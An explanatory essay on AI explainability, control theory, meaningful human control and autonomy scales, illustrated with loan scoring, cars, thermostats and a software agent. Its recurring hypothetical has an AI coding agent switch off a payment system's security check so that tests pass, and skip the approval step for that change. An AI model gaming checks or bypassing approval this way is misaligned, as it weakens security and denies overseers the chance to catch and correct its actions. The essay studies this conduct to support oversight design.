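# Control of Autonomous AI and the Limits of Explanation Requirements for Regulated Systems

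## Background: learned models, regulated decisions and the link between explanation and control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds software for tasks people associate with human judgement, such as reading a medical scan, estimating a risk or writing a program. Most AI systems in use today come from machine learning, in which developers use a mathematical procedure to extract a pattern from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. Banks and hospitals already use such systems, and aviation is starting to. People often cannot find out why a system produced a particular result, which is a problem of explanation. They may also be unable to make a system do what they intend or prevent it from doing what they don't, including by stopping or correcting it, which is a problem of control.

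### A refused loan and a software agent

Someone applies to a bank for a loan. A scoring model estimates the risk of default from what the bank knows about the applicant (income, existing debts, missed payments). The estimate is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant wants to know why, and whether the refusal was a mistake.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, to replace an outdated payment component in its software. For several hours the agent reads and edits files, runs tests, and makes further edits based on the error messages. When an engineer checks that afternoon, the agent has changed two hundred files and, in one of them, switched off a security check because the check made a test fail. The engineer would like to know why, but more urgently needs a way to notice such changes earlier and undo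 them.

The scoring model produces a number, and the bank decides what to do with it. The agent's outputs are actions, and each one changes the situation in which it takes the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, rates agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which gives people less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

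### From written rules to learned parameters

Programmers write the rules that an ordinary program follows. If a bank's software refuses every applicant whose debts take up more than 40 per cent of their income, a programmer typed the figure 40 into the code, and a memo from the credit department may give the reason. Large programs can be very hard to follow too, but people at least know where to look for a reason. The same was true of early commercial AI. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, describe the "expert systems" of that period as explicit symbolic knowledge, from which a person could read off a chain of reasoning.

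Developers of a learned model choose its general form, the data and the training procedure. Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that they do not normally choose the values of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes. Training sets those values. In the scoring model, the parameters start at arbitrary values. The model computes a default risk for a past borrower, and the procedure compares that figure with whether the borrower defaulted. It then works out roughly which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more borrowers, many thousands of times. This procedure is easier to understand than the model it produces. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine learning course often have to program the central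 step themselves.

How much of a mystery depends on the model's form. The simplest scoring models are logistic regressions. If $p$ is the estimated probability of default and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the facts about the applicant, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n .$$

The parameters are $b$ and the weights $w_i$, and each weight has a fixed meaning. Suppose $x_3$ counts missed payments and training has set $w_3$ to 0.7. Then each additional missed payment multiplies the odds of default by $e^{0.7}$, about two, for every applicant. An analyst can redo the computation with a calculator.

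A neural network puts layers of intermediate quantities, called neurons, between the facts and the result. With a single such layer,

$$h_j = g\Big(a_j + \sum_i u_{ji}x_i\Big), \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j v_j h_j ,$$

where $g$ is a function with a bend in it, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The bend gives the network its power and also takes away the fixed meaning of the weights. A missed payment now works through all the neurons at once, and which of them respond depends on the applicant's income, debts and everything else. It may raise the risk sharply for one applicant and hardly at all for another, and no single parameter records either fact. Even a small network, with 20 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, has 12,301 parameters.

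The language models inside software agents have billions of numerical parameters. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, reports that anyone who looks inside one finds huge tables of numbers that somehow carry out important cognitive work. Quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, he says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

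So a person can know the value of every parameter in a model and still not know how it arrives at its results. Zednik notes that developers usually have these values but are often the first to ask for an explanation, because they need to show that the system works or find out why it fails. He adds that networks often learn high-level representations, patterns that stand for something abstract in the data, and these do not line up neatly with individual parameters. The parameter values may therefore also be the wrong level of detail for an explanation.

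### Three sources of opacity

Such a system is commonly called a black box, because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. *How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three obstacles that the term covers: secrecy, the reader's lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of machine learning itself. Most later writers use this distinction.

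The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. A bank may keep its scoring formula from applicants to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. If the bank rents the model, the supplier may keep the workings secret from the bank too. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, and it can be confidential, as when a supplier opens its files only to a supervisor.

A system can be opaque because the reader lacks the expertise to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a study that takes its examples from the armed forces, stresses that people often overlook how a system can be understandable in principle but not to those who have to use it. If the bank sends the refused applicant its logistic regression, the model is no longer secret, but most applicants still won't understand it. Disclosure helps here only when somebody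 competent, such as a consumer body, a court's expert or a supervisor, reads the material for the applicant or explains it to them.

Disclosure does not reduce opacity that comes from a model's complexity. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), experts who examine the source code, architecture, trained parameters and datasets may still find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to produce a decision. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "standard" opacity, because it is what people usually mean by a black box, and links it to machine learning in particular. Research into the model's workings can reduce this opacity, as can choosing a simpler model.

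Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for whom a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time when that person does not know all the elements relevant to explaining it. When Humphreys calls some elements "impossible" to know, he means impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore make more of these elements knowable, though not necessarily all of them.

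In real cases these obstacles can occur together. An applicant scored by a rented neural network faces all of them, and a law that ended the secrecy would not make the network any less complex. A traditional credit score based on logistic regression has little complexity, so people who call it a "black box" are objecting to secrecy or to the lack of anyone who can read the formula. With the software agent, the company already has the log of commands and engineers who can read it, although several hours of log may be more than anyone will read carefully. To explain why the underlying model switched off the security check, the engineers would have to interpret billions of parameters, which the company does not have if it rents the model.

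### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Writers on AI policy often treat these words as synonyms. The loan shows why that causes trouble.

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, such as its purpose, data, tests and limits. The bank is transparent if it publishes that a model scores all applications and was trained on ten years of the bank's own loans. It would also publish how often the model errs and that it performs poorly for the recently self-employed. The refused applicant can learn all this and still not know which facts counted against them.

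Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its output. The word also refers to research aimed at this understanding. The logistic regression is highly interpretable, while the neural network has little interpretability. Interpretability depends on how well a competent reader can understand the model, not on whether the bank tells the applicant anything.

An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a model or an organisation reached a result. An example is "We refused your application mainly because of three missed payments since January." An explanation can serve its recipient well or badly, and it can also be false.

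Each of these can occur without the others. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a simple linear regression is interpretable, but its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Conversely, a bank can apply a separate method to an uninterpretable network after a decision and send out a fluent letter of reasons, but Gyevnar and colleagues warn that such accounts may distort the causes at work in the model.

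Different people also need different explanations, and a letter that satisfies a loan applicant would be almost useless to the others involved. In Zednik's version of the loan example, a bank teller has to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on, while the engineers need to identify and change the quantities inside the model. An examiner has to determine whether the system obeys the rules on privacy, discrimination and fraud.

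Official bodies define explainability and related terms differently. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how a decision was made, and interpretability concerns why it was made and what it means to the user. This nearly swaps the meanings that explainability and interpretability have in other usage. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no common definition of explainability among financial authorities. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks for easily understood information that enables affected people to understand how an outcome arose.

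In practice, a bank could satisfy the American wording with a technical file that no customer will ever see, but that file would not satisfy the OECD's. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that definitions also differ between fields, with computer scientists treating transparency as a property of an algorithm and the law treating it as a quality of the interactions between a system and the people around it. They say the law values transparency for what it makes possible, such as holding somebody to account.

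### What makes a system regulated

A system is regulated when an organisation may use it only on conditions that a public authority sets and can enforce. Regulation usually depends on what the system is used for, not on its technology. The same kind of network can recommend films with little supervision, but once it scores loan applicants it falls under banking and consumer rules and, in Europe, under the EU AI Act, which lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Whether the software agent counts as regulated depends mostly on whose software it changes. If it changes a bank's payment system, for example, its work falls under the bank's supervisor.

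Bank supervisors worried about black boxes well before neural networks were used in lending. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was preparing to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recall its warning that a "black box" which bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the resulting ratings. Supervisors now generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities, because a model that underprices risk without anyone noticing can damage the bank, and a model that discriminates unlawfully harms its customers. But only a few national authorities have guidelines on managing the risks of models, and most of these never mention explainability. They imply it through their requirements on documentation, validation and senior managers' understanding.

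Medical regulation puts more weight on how well a device performs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise an AI-enabled medical device before it goes on sale. In a statement that appears in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency describes a focused review of overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies covered a suitably diverse group of patients. Evidence can answer these questions even when nobody can follow the device's computation. By September 2026, the FDA's list had reached 1,614 devices, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None used generative AI or a large language model.

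Learned models are hardest to accommodate in aviation, because its safety method assumes that engineers write the software themselves. Engineers start from a requirement for the whole aircraft, break it down into requirements for each component, write code to meet them and test the code against them. In a trained network, no line of code corresponds to a given requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of such a model cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

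In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA acknowledged that it may not always be possible to open the black box, and that developers may then have to deal with the remaining risk by other means. It said it would at first accept components built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples, as with the past borrowers) only outside the most safety-critical classes. In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a successor that covers further techniques, including learning by trial and error.

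### The claim that joins explanation to control

Much of the public argument for explanation requirements rests on the claims that people lose control of AI systems as the systems act with less human involvement, and that keeping control requires explanations of how the systems reach their results. Supporters conclude that the law should require such explanations wherever it regulates AI.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* that as AI becomes more capable, its autonomy grows at the expense of human control. Amodei argues that people who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out.

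## What control of a machine means

Whether people lose control of AI as it becomes more autonomous depends on what counts as control, because a machine can be under control by one definition but not by another. Control theory, the branch of engineering used in autopilots and chemical plants, defines it mathematically. Writers on AI safety usually mean something closer to obedience, and some philosophers tie control to moral responsibility.

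### Steering a car and knowing where it is

Control theorists describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, determines what happens next. For a simple machine that moves in steps, the rule is

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $u(t)$ is the input that a person or a device chooses. The matrix $A$ (a table of numbers) fixes how the state changes by itself, and $B$ fixes how the input acts on it. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. To check this for a state of $n$ numbers, an engineer puts the columns of $B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B$ side by side in one matrix and finds its rank, the number of independent directions among the columns. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is $n$.

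Take a car on a straight road. Its state is its position in metres and its speed in metres per second, and one step lasts a second. In each step the position grows by the speed, and a single pedal for accelerating and braking adds $u$ to the speed:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad [B,\,AB]=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

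The two columns point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the car is controllable. The pedal changes the speed in one step and, through the speed, the position in the next. To get from position $p_0$ and speed $v_0$ to position $p^*$ and speed $v^*$ in two steps, the driver needs

$$u(0)=p^*-p_0-2v_0,\qquad u(1)=v^*-v_0-u(0).$$

A parked car that has to stand still ten metres further on needs $u(0)=10$ and then $u(1)=-10$.

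The same formula would move the car a kilometre in two seconds. Pellegrino (2023) discusses a similar oddity in *Control Theory*, a set of lecture notes. The theory implies that a machine can get to any reachable state in an arbitrarily short time, which is false of a car. The equation does not limit the size of the input, but real engines and brakes do. Full rank therefore means that the pedal acts on the right quantities, but does not guarantee that it is strong enough.

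Suppose the instruments show $y(t)=Cx(t)$. The system is observable if the driver can work out its state from these readings and the known inputs. *Controllability and Observability*, a course text from Rutgers University, gives the matching test, that the rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ must also have rank $n$. If the car has only a speedometer, $C$ and $CA$ are both $(0,1)$, so the rank is only 1. Two cars at the same speed, one 50 metres from a wall and the other 500, will show the same readings as long as their drivers use the pedal in the same way. A driver can add up the speeds to get the distance covered, but can't work out where the car started.

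So this car is controllable but not observable. A passenger who follows the journey on a satellite map can work out the car's position and speed but has no pedal to control it. Here $C=(1,0)$, and the observability matrix has rank 2 because two successive positions determine the speed.

Suitable inputs exist for a controllable system, but the driver may not know what they are. The formula for $u(0)$ contains $p_0$, which a driver with only a speedometer doesn't have. A plan worked out in advance would also fail in an unexpected headwind. Feedback control deals with such disturbances by repeatedly measuring, comparing the measurement with the target and correcting the input. When engineers can't measure the state directly, they build an observer, which *Observers Intro 1* (2017) describes as a procedure that estimates the state from past inputs and outputs using a model of the system. What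 people have to observe depends on what they are trying to control. No observer can recover the position from the speedometer, but a driver who only wants to hold 100 kilometres an hour doesn't need the position.

### Carrying the definitions over to generative models

Nobody can write down a small matrix $A$ for a language model, so *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) keeps the definitions but replaces the rank test with sampling. The paper treats a conversation as the system, the text so far as its state and the user's next prompt as the input. A readout function turns each answer into a measured value, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. A value is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. The model is controllable over a range if every value in that range is reachable from every opening.

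To estimate what is reachable, they divide the range into $N$ bins and collect $m$ answers to randomly drawn prompts. If

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sample includes every bin that comes up with probability $p$ or more. With ten bins and both $\delta$ and $p$ at 0.05, 104 answers are enough. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals. The researchers repeat it for many openings and count a bin as controllable if it is reachable from a large enough share of them, in their experiments 90 per cent.

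In one experiment, three small open models wrote stories of a requested formality and were told after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without example stories in the prompt, none covered the whole range of formality within five rounds. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot the target. Larger versions of Qwen covered more of the range, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average when it had one attempt and no examples. Random scores would miss by about 0.33. So a model may be able to produce nearly every level of formality and still not produce the one the user requests.

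These models are far smaller than those that run software agents today. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their guarantees do not transfer to other prompts, openings or measurements, so the method is more useful than the scores.

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), an article for control engineers, extends the approach to the inside of the model. It describes a generative model as four nested loops. The innermost combines information across the pieces of a text, the next passes the result through the network's layers, the third builds the answer step by step, and the outermost is the exchange with the world. Anyone with a copy of the model can read and change the quantities inside it while it runs. One technique estimates from a layer's activity how negative the text is becoming and, if the estimate leaves a permitted range, adds the smallest correction that brings it back.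 In a test on the language model Llama-3-8B, this made the output less negative and left it about as natural.

In the outermost loop, a user can only send prompts and see what comes back. The state now includes databases, websites and other people, which nobody has modelled. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this loop, where software agents work, the hardest to govern. They add that nobody has yet combined controllers for the four loops into one.

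Position and speed are the obvious quantities to measure in a car, but somebody has to choose the readout for a language model, and the formality scores came from another neural network. A readout for "safe" would be harder to get right. "Unreachable" also means less for a language model than for a car. Amo Alonso and Pavone say that no permitted sequence of prompts can produce the formality scores a model failed to reach, but the sampling theorem shows only that prompts drawn as in the test rarely or never produce them. In fact, Cheng and colleagues checked that some input does produce the scores they requested, including the extremes. The difference matters because someone looking for a harmful output will not draw prompts at random.

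I think the largest omission in any textbook definition of control is who is in control. If every possible output has a prompt that produces it, an attacker can use that prompt too. Developers want harmful outputs to be unreachable for everyone, so a model that is controllable over all possible outputs would be dangerous.

### An order to stop a car

In the AI safety literature, control mostly means that a machine does what people tell it or want it to do. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects dozens of such definitions, then distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

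- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, the system infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, the system waits for no order at all. It stops at a gym, because by its own assessment the passenger would benefit from a workout.

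As control moves from explicit to delegated, more decisions pass from the passenger to the software. Yampolskiy says the AI is in charge under delegated control. The software is most obedient under explicit control, but on a highway this is also the most dangerous kind, so obedience is a poor measure of whether people get what they intend.

But suppose the passenger asked to stop because of a smell of smoke. A system under aligned control that drives on to a rest stop ten kilometres away has guessed wrong, and the passenger now needs a second order ("No, now!") to override the guess. The four kinds of control don't specify whether it would. A car could interpret orders freely and still accept every correction, or it could follow orders literally and accept no new one until it has finished. The four kinds are better understood as ways of interpreting an order than as a measure of how much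 control the passenger keeps.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophical debate began with weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and the phrase still has no generally accepted definition. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token involvement. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome, but has neither the information nor the options to decide anything.

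*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make the process no longer the person's own. The paper counts the machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

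They call one of them tracking. It requires the system's behaviour to vary with the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do in different circumstances, and a good record does not establish it. The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law even when its passenger is in a hurry.

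The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition, and there is a gap in responsibility.

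On this account, a person can control a machine without operating it directly. A commander who understands a weapon well and sends it only into situations it can handle may control it without approving each shot. Engineers can also increase control by changing the machine's surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars a separate lane so they never meet a cyclist. Having control does not make the use good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is to blame for that reason.

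Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons do not always settle what to do. Two job applicants may have such different strengths that neither is the better choice overall, in which case responsiveness to reasons doesn't determine which one a system should recommend. He also notes that the account deliberately leaves open what it takes to understand a system's capabilities. It could mean knowing how the system usually behaves, or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. Liu and Xu hold the stricter view that people must understand how an AI system makes its decisions. The difference matters a lot for explanation requirements because tests and experience can teach someone how a system usually behaves without revealing its inner logic.

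### A thermostat, an autopilot and the software agent

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting. In control theory, the room's state is its temperature. The heating changes the temperature and the sensor measures it, so the room is controllable and observable, although a heater can't cool a room in August, just as a real car can't cover a kilometre in two seconds. This is explicit control in Yampolskiy's terms, since a thermostat set to 21 degrees will heat an empty house to 21 degrees with the windows open. Tracing is easy to satisfy because the owner knows what the device does and expects to pay the bill. Tracking holds as long as the temperature at the sensor is a good guide to the owner's comfort, but it fails beside a sunny window, where the thermostat responds to the sunshine much as the classifier responded to the snow.

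The pilot sets an altitude and a heading, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold them. Liu and Xu describe this as a change from operating the aircraft directly to adjusting parameters. The aircraft is controllable within the limits of its engines and wings and observable while its sensors work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute many crashes to faulty sensor data. Holding a set altitude is explicit control, but automatic collision avoidance does not fit neatly into any of Yampolskiy's kinds of control. The aircraft swerves without an order, as under delegated control, yet the pilot can override the manoeuvre. Tracing also covers what people did before take-off. The pilot has a duty to check that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and because no pilot can check everything, part of that duty falls on mechanics, inspectors and designers.

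Now suppose the engineer had told the software agent to replace the payment component and make all the tests pass, and the agent had done so partly by switching off the security check. The engineers can restore any earlier version of the files, so their control over the files is nearly complete, but they can't recall a payment that the altered software has already sent. They can see every command in the log, but not the model's internal computation. The agent followed the order literally, as a system under explicit control does.

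Tracking failed because the agent's edits responded only to the test results, not to the company's reason for running the tests, which was to keep payments secure. Tracing may have failed as well. The model's developer may know that agents sometimes disable checks and expect customers to review the changes, while the engineer accepts responsibility for the payment system but does not know that an agent might change its security settings. The same gap appears in the weapons case, where the programmers correspond to the developer and the commanders to the engineer.

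### Prediction, alignment, oversight and degrees of control

Predicting what a machine will do helps people decide when to step in, but it does not give them the means to do so, just as astronomers can predict eclipses but cannot prevent them. Control does not require prediction either, since an engineer can stop an agent without being able to predict its next edit.

Alignment is a match between what a system pursues and what people want. Yampolskiy quotes Worley's formal definition, under which a system is aligned with a person over a set of options if, whenever the person ranks one option at least as high as another, the system does too. This definition doesn't require the person to be able to stop the system, so an aligned system could be unstoppable. Control doesn't require alignment in this sense either, since people can control a thermostat, which ranks nothing. Meaningful human control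 overlaps with alignment, since Kozlovski treats tracking as a form of the alignment problem, but tracing also requires a person who can answer for the result.

Human oversight is supervision by a person who can understand, overrule or stop a system. It is one means of control, but some systems, such as thermostats, don't need it minute to minute. A supervisor with the authority to overrule a system may still notice its mistakes too late to intervene.

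Control also comes in degrees. Cheng and colleagues measure how much of the desired range is reachable, from what share of starting points, and how far the result falls from the request. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking increases as a system responds more readily to its controllers' reasons. Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement, is distinct from all of these quantities.

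Control can also be measured in terms of time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that, for any action relevant to safety, the people and tools overseeing an AI system must be able to detect a problem and intervene faster than the system acts. If they can't, the system has to run more slowly, or its outputs have to wait until oversight catches up. If losses have already occurred, the operator should halt the system, audit everything it did in the meantime and repair the harm, then change its design before restarting it.

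The engineer in the example first checked on the agent after several hours, so until then the company could control the agent's edits only to the extent that it could undo them afterwards. If the edits had needed approval before reaching the live payment system, the engineer would have had far more control without understanding the model any better. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also requires that a deployment never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. If a company's payments stop whenever its agent stops, the engineer can still stop the agent, but the company may be unwilling to accept the disruption.

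## What autonomy means and how it is measured

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. Researchers have proposed many scales for it, and a system can rank high on one and low on another. The most influential scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles remotely. Each of the scale's ten levels divides a decision differently between a person and a computer.

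### One line from person to machine

At level 1 the person decides and does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

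A bank is at level 5 if a loan officer has to approve each refusal that the scoring model suggests. If the software sends out the refusals itself and gives the officer a list in the evening, the bank moves to level 7.

This scale treats any increase in automation as a loss of human control, so it cannot represent a design that increases both. It also measures two different things, since levels 2 to 6 differ in who chooses, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Sheridan and two colleagues later divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing and executing), which a designer can automate to different degrees. In 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Single scales are still used, for instance in the car industry's six levels of driving automation.

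### A camera, an elevator and the software agent

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman plots automation and human control on separate axes. He treats automation and autonomy as the same quantity, and illustrates the scheme with four ways to give a hospital patient morphine. A drip bag that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors adds automation but no patient control, and it cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes adds control, but needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The fourth design keeps the trigger and uses automation to make it safer. Sensors and machine learning help choose a suitable dose, and the device is connected to a control centre that monitors hundreds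 of others.

A phone camera fits the scheme well. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the screen shows the picture before the user takes it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can see the mistake and touch the person's face on the screen to refocus. Even if the photograph turns out badly, it does no harm.

The elevator is a harder case because a passenger chooses little more than a floor. Software decides which car comes, and it won't open the doors between floors whatever the passenger presses. Shneiderman still presents the elevator as an example of high automation with appropriate human control. That makes sense if control means getting the intended result, but not if it means making many of the decisions. The passenger also depends on people who did their work earlier, such as the engineers who gave the elevator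 triply redundant protection against falling. Firefighters have an override that passengers lack.

The software agent from the earlier example is highly automated, but its place on the control axis depends on how a company uses it. One company reviews every change before it reaches the live payment system, while another with the same model and tools lets changes go live at once. Neither has a preview like the camera's, because the engineer sees the result only after the agent has edited two hundred files. Shneiderman recommends actions that are rapid, incremental and reversible. The agent's edits meet this standard, but payments already sent do not.

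Shneiderman's diagram shows that some products combine high automation with high control, but he accepts that designers can't achieve this for airbags and pacemakers, which have to act before anyone could intervene. For these devices, careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use have to replace supervision. Liu and Xu apply his scheme to trading algorithms, which can destabilise a market before a trader reacts. Engineers can test an airbag's one narrow task thousands of times, whereas a trading algorithm interacts with other algorithms whose behaviour its designers don't know.

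Shneiderman also marks danger zones for excessive automation and excessive human control. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of excessive automation. Its flight control software relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the software, and nobody had trained the pilots to switch it off. Too much human control can also be deadly, so an aircraft's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. But Shneiderman offers no way to measure either axis and leaves objective measures to future research.

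### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest steps | Plans and directs the whole task; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
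| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and seeks the user's preferences and expertise | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches an action that needs approval | Chooses in advance which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them |
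| 5 | Observer | Makes all decisions and finds ways around obstacles | Can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

To show that autonomy can change while the model and tools stay the same, Feng and colleagues take one agent through all five levels on the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the level 2 agent meets a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The level 4 agent asks for passwords at login screens and skips anything else it can't open. The level 5 agent changes its plan and continues.

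The user loses the most control between levels 2 and 3, where they may no longer be able to take over the work, and between levels 4 and 5, where only the off-switch remains. Level 4 is also less secure than it looks, because the agent may not recognize that an action needs approval. If the engineer had been the software agent's approver, the agent would have needed permission for consequential actions, but it could have treated the security check as one more failing test and never asked. Feng and colleagues list such missed requests as an open problem, along with users who approve requests without reading them.

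The definition of a user includes other AI systems. An agent that consults a second agent at every step could therefore count as level 3 even if no person is involved. Anyone using the levels in regulation has to trace the chain of requests back to a human and assess that person's involvement.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability (how well it performs tasks). A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task, as a thermostat does.

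Some companies already rate what an agent can do separately from how much autonomy it may have in a given use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes one such framework at a large enterprise, where the capability rating informs the permitted autonomy but doesn't determine it.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its company's costs in a simulated beer distribution game, in which the companies of a supply chain order stock from one another. More autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those near the customer. This is evidence that more autonomy does not always make an agent better, although costs in one game are a narrow measure of capability.

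One objection is that involving a person costs money. Suppose the software agent takes 400 actions on the payment job and the engineer needs 30 seconds to approve each. The approvals take three hours and twenty minutes, which may cost more than the job is worth. A competitor that drops them can charge less. Feng and colleagues suspect that benchmarks also push research towards automation, because they typically score how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself. In another framework, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, higher levels of autonomy become available as capability grows.

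The objection undermines the expectation that developers will choose the safer level if left to themselves, but not the technical claim, since they can still build in the approvals. The time spent on approvals also depends on which actions need them. If the engineer approves only the ten that affect security settings or live systems, that time falls to five minutes, but somebody has to identify those ten in advance.

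The person who works with an agent doesn't necessarily choose its level of autonomy either. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, points out that one person may select the level, another may benefit from the system, and a third may answer for the consequences. For example, a manager who saves three hours on approvals doesn't necessarily bear the loss when a payment fails.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, issued by an outside body, that would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent was given a new tool. If the law made certificates compulsory, they could take some of the choice of autonomy level away from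 competing firms.

The proposed test first runs the agent without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user becomes gradually more involved until it succeeds, and the amount of involvement needed determines the level. The rating therefore depends partly on capability. Of two agents built to run unattended, the one that fails more tasks gets the lower autonomy rating, even though its user is no more involved in its daily work.

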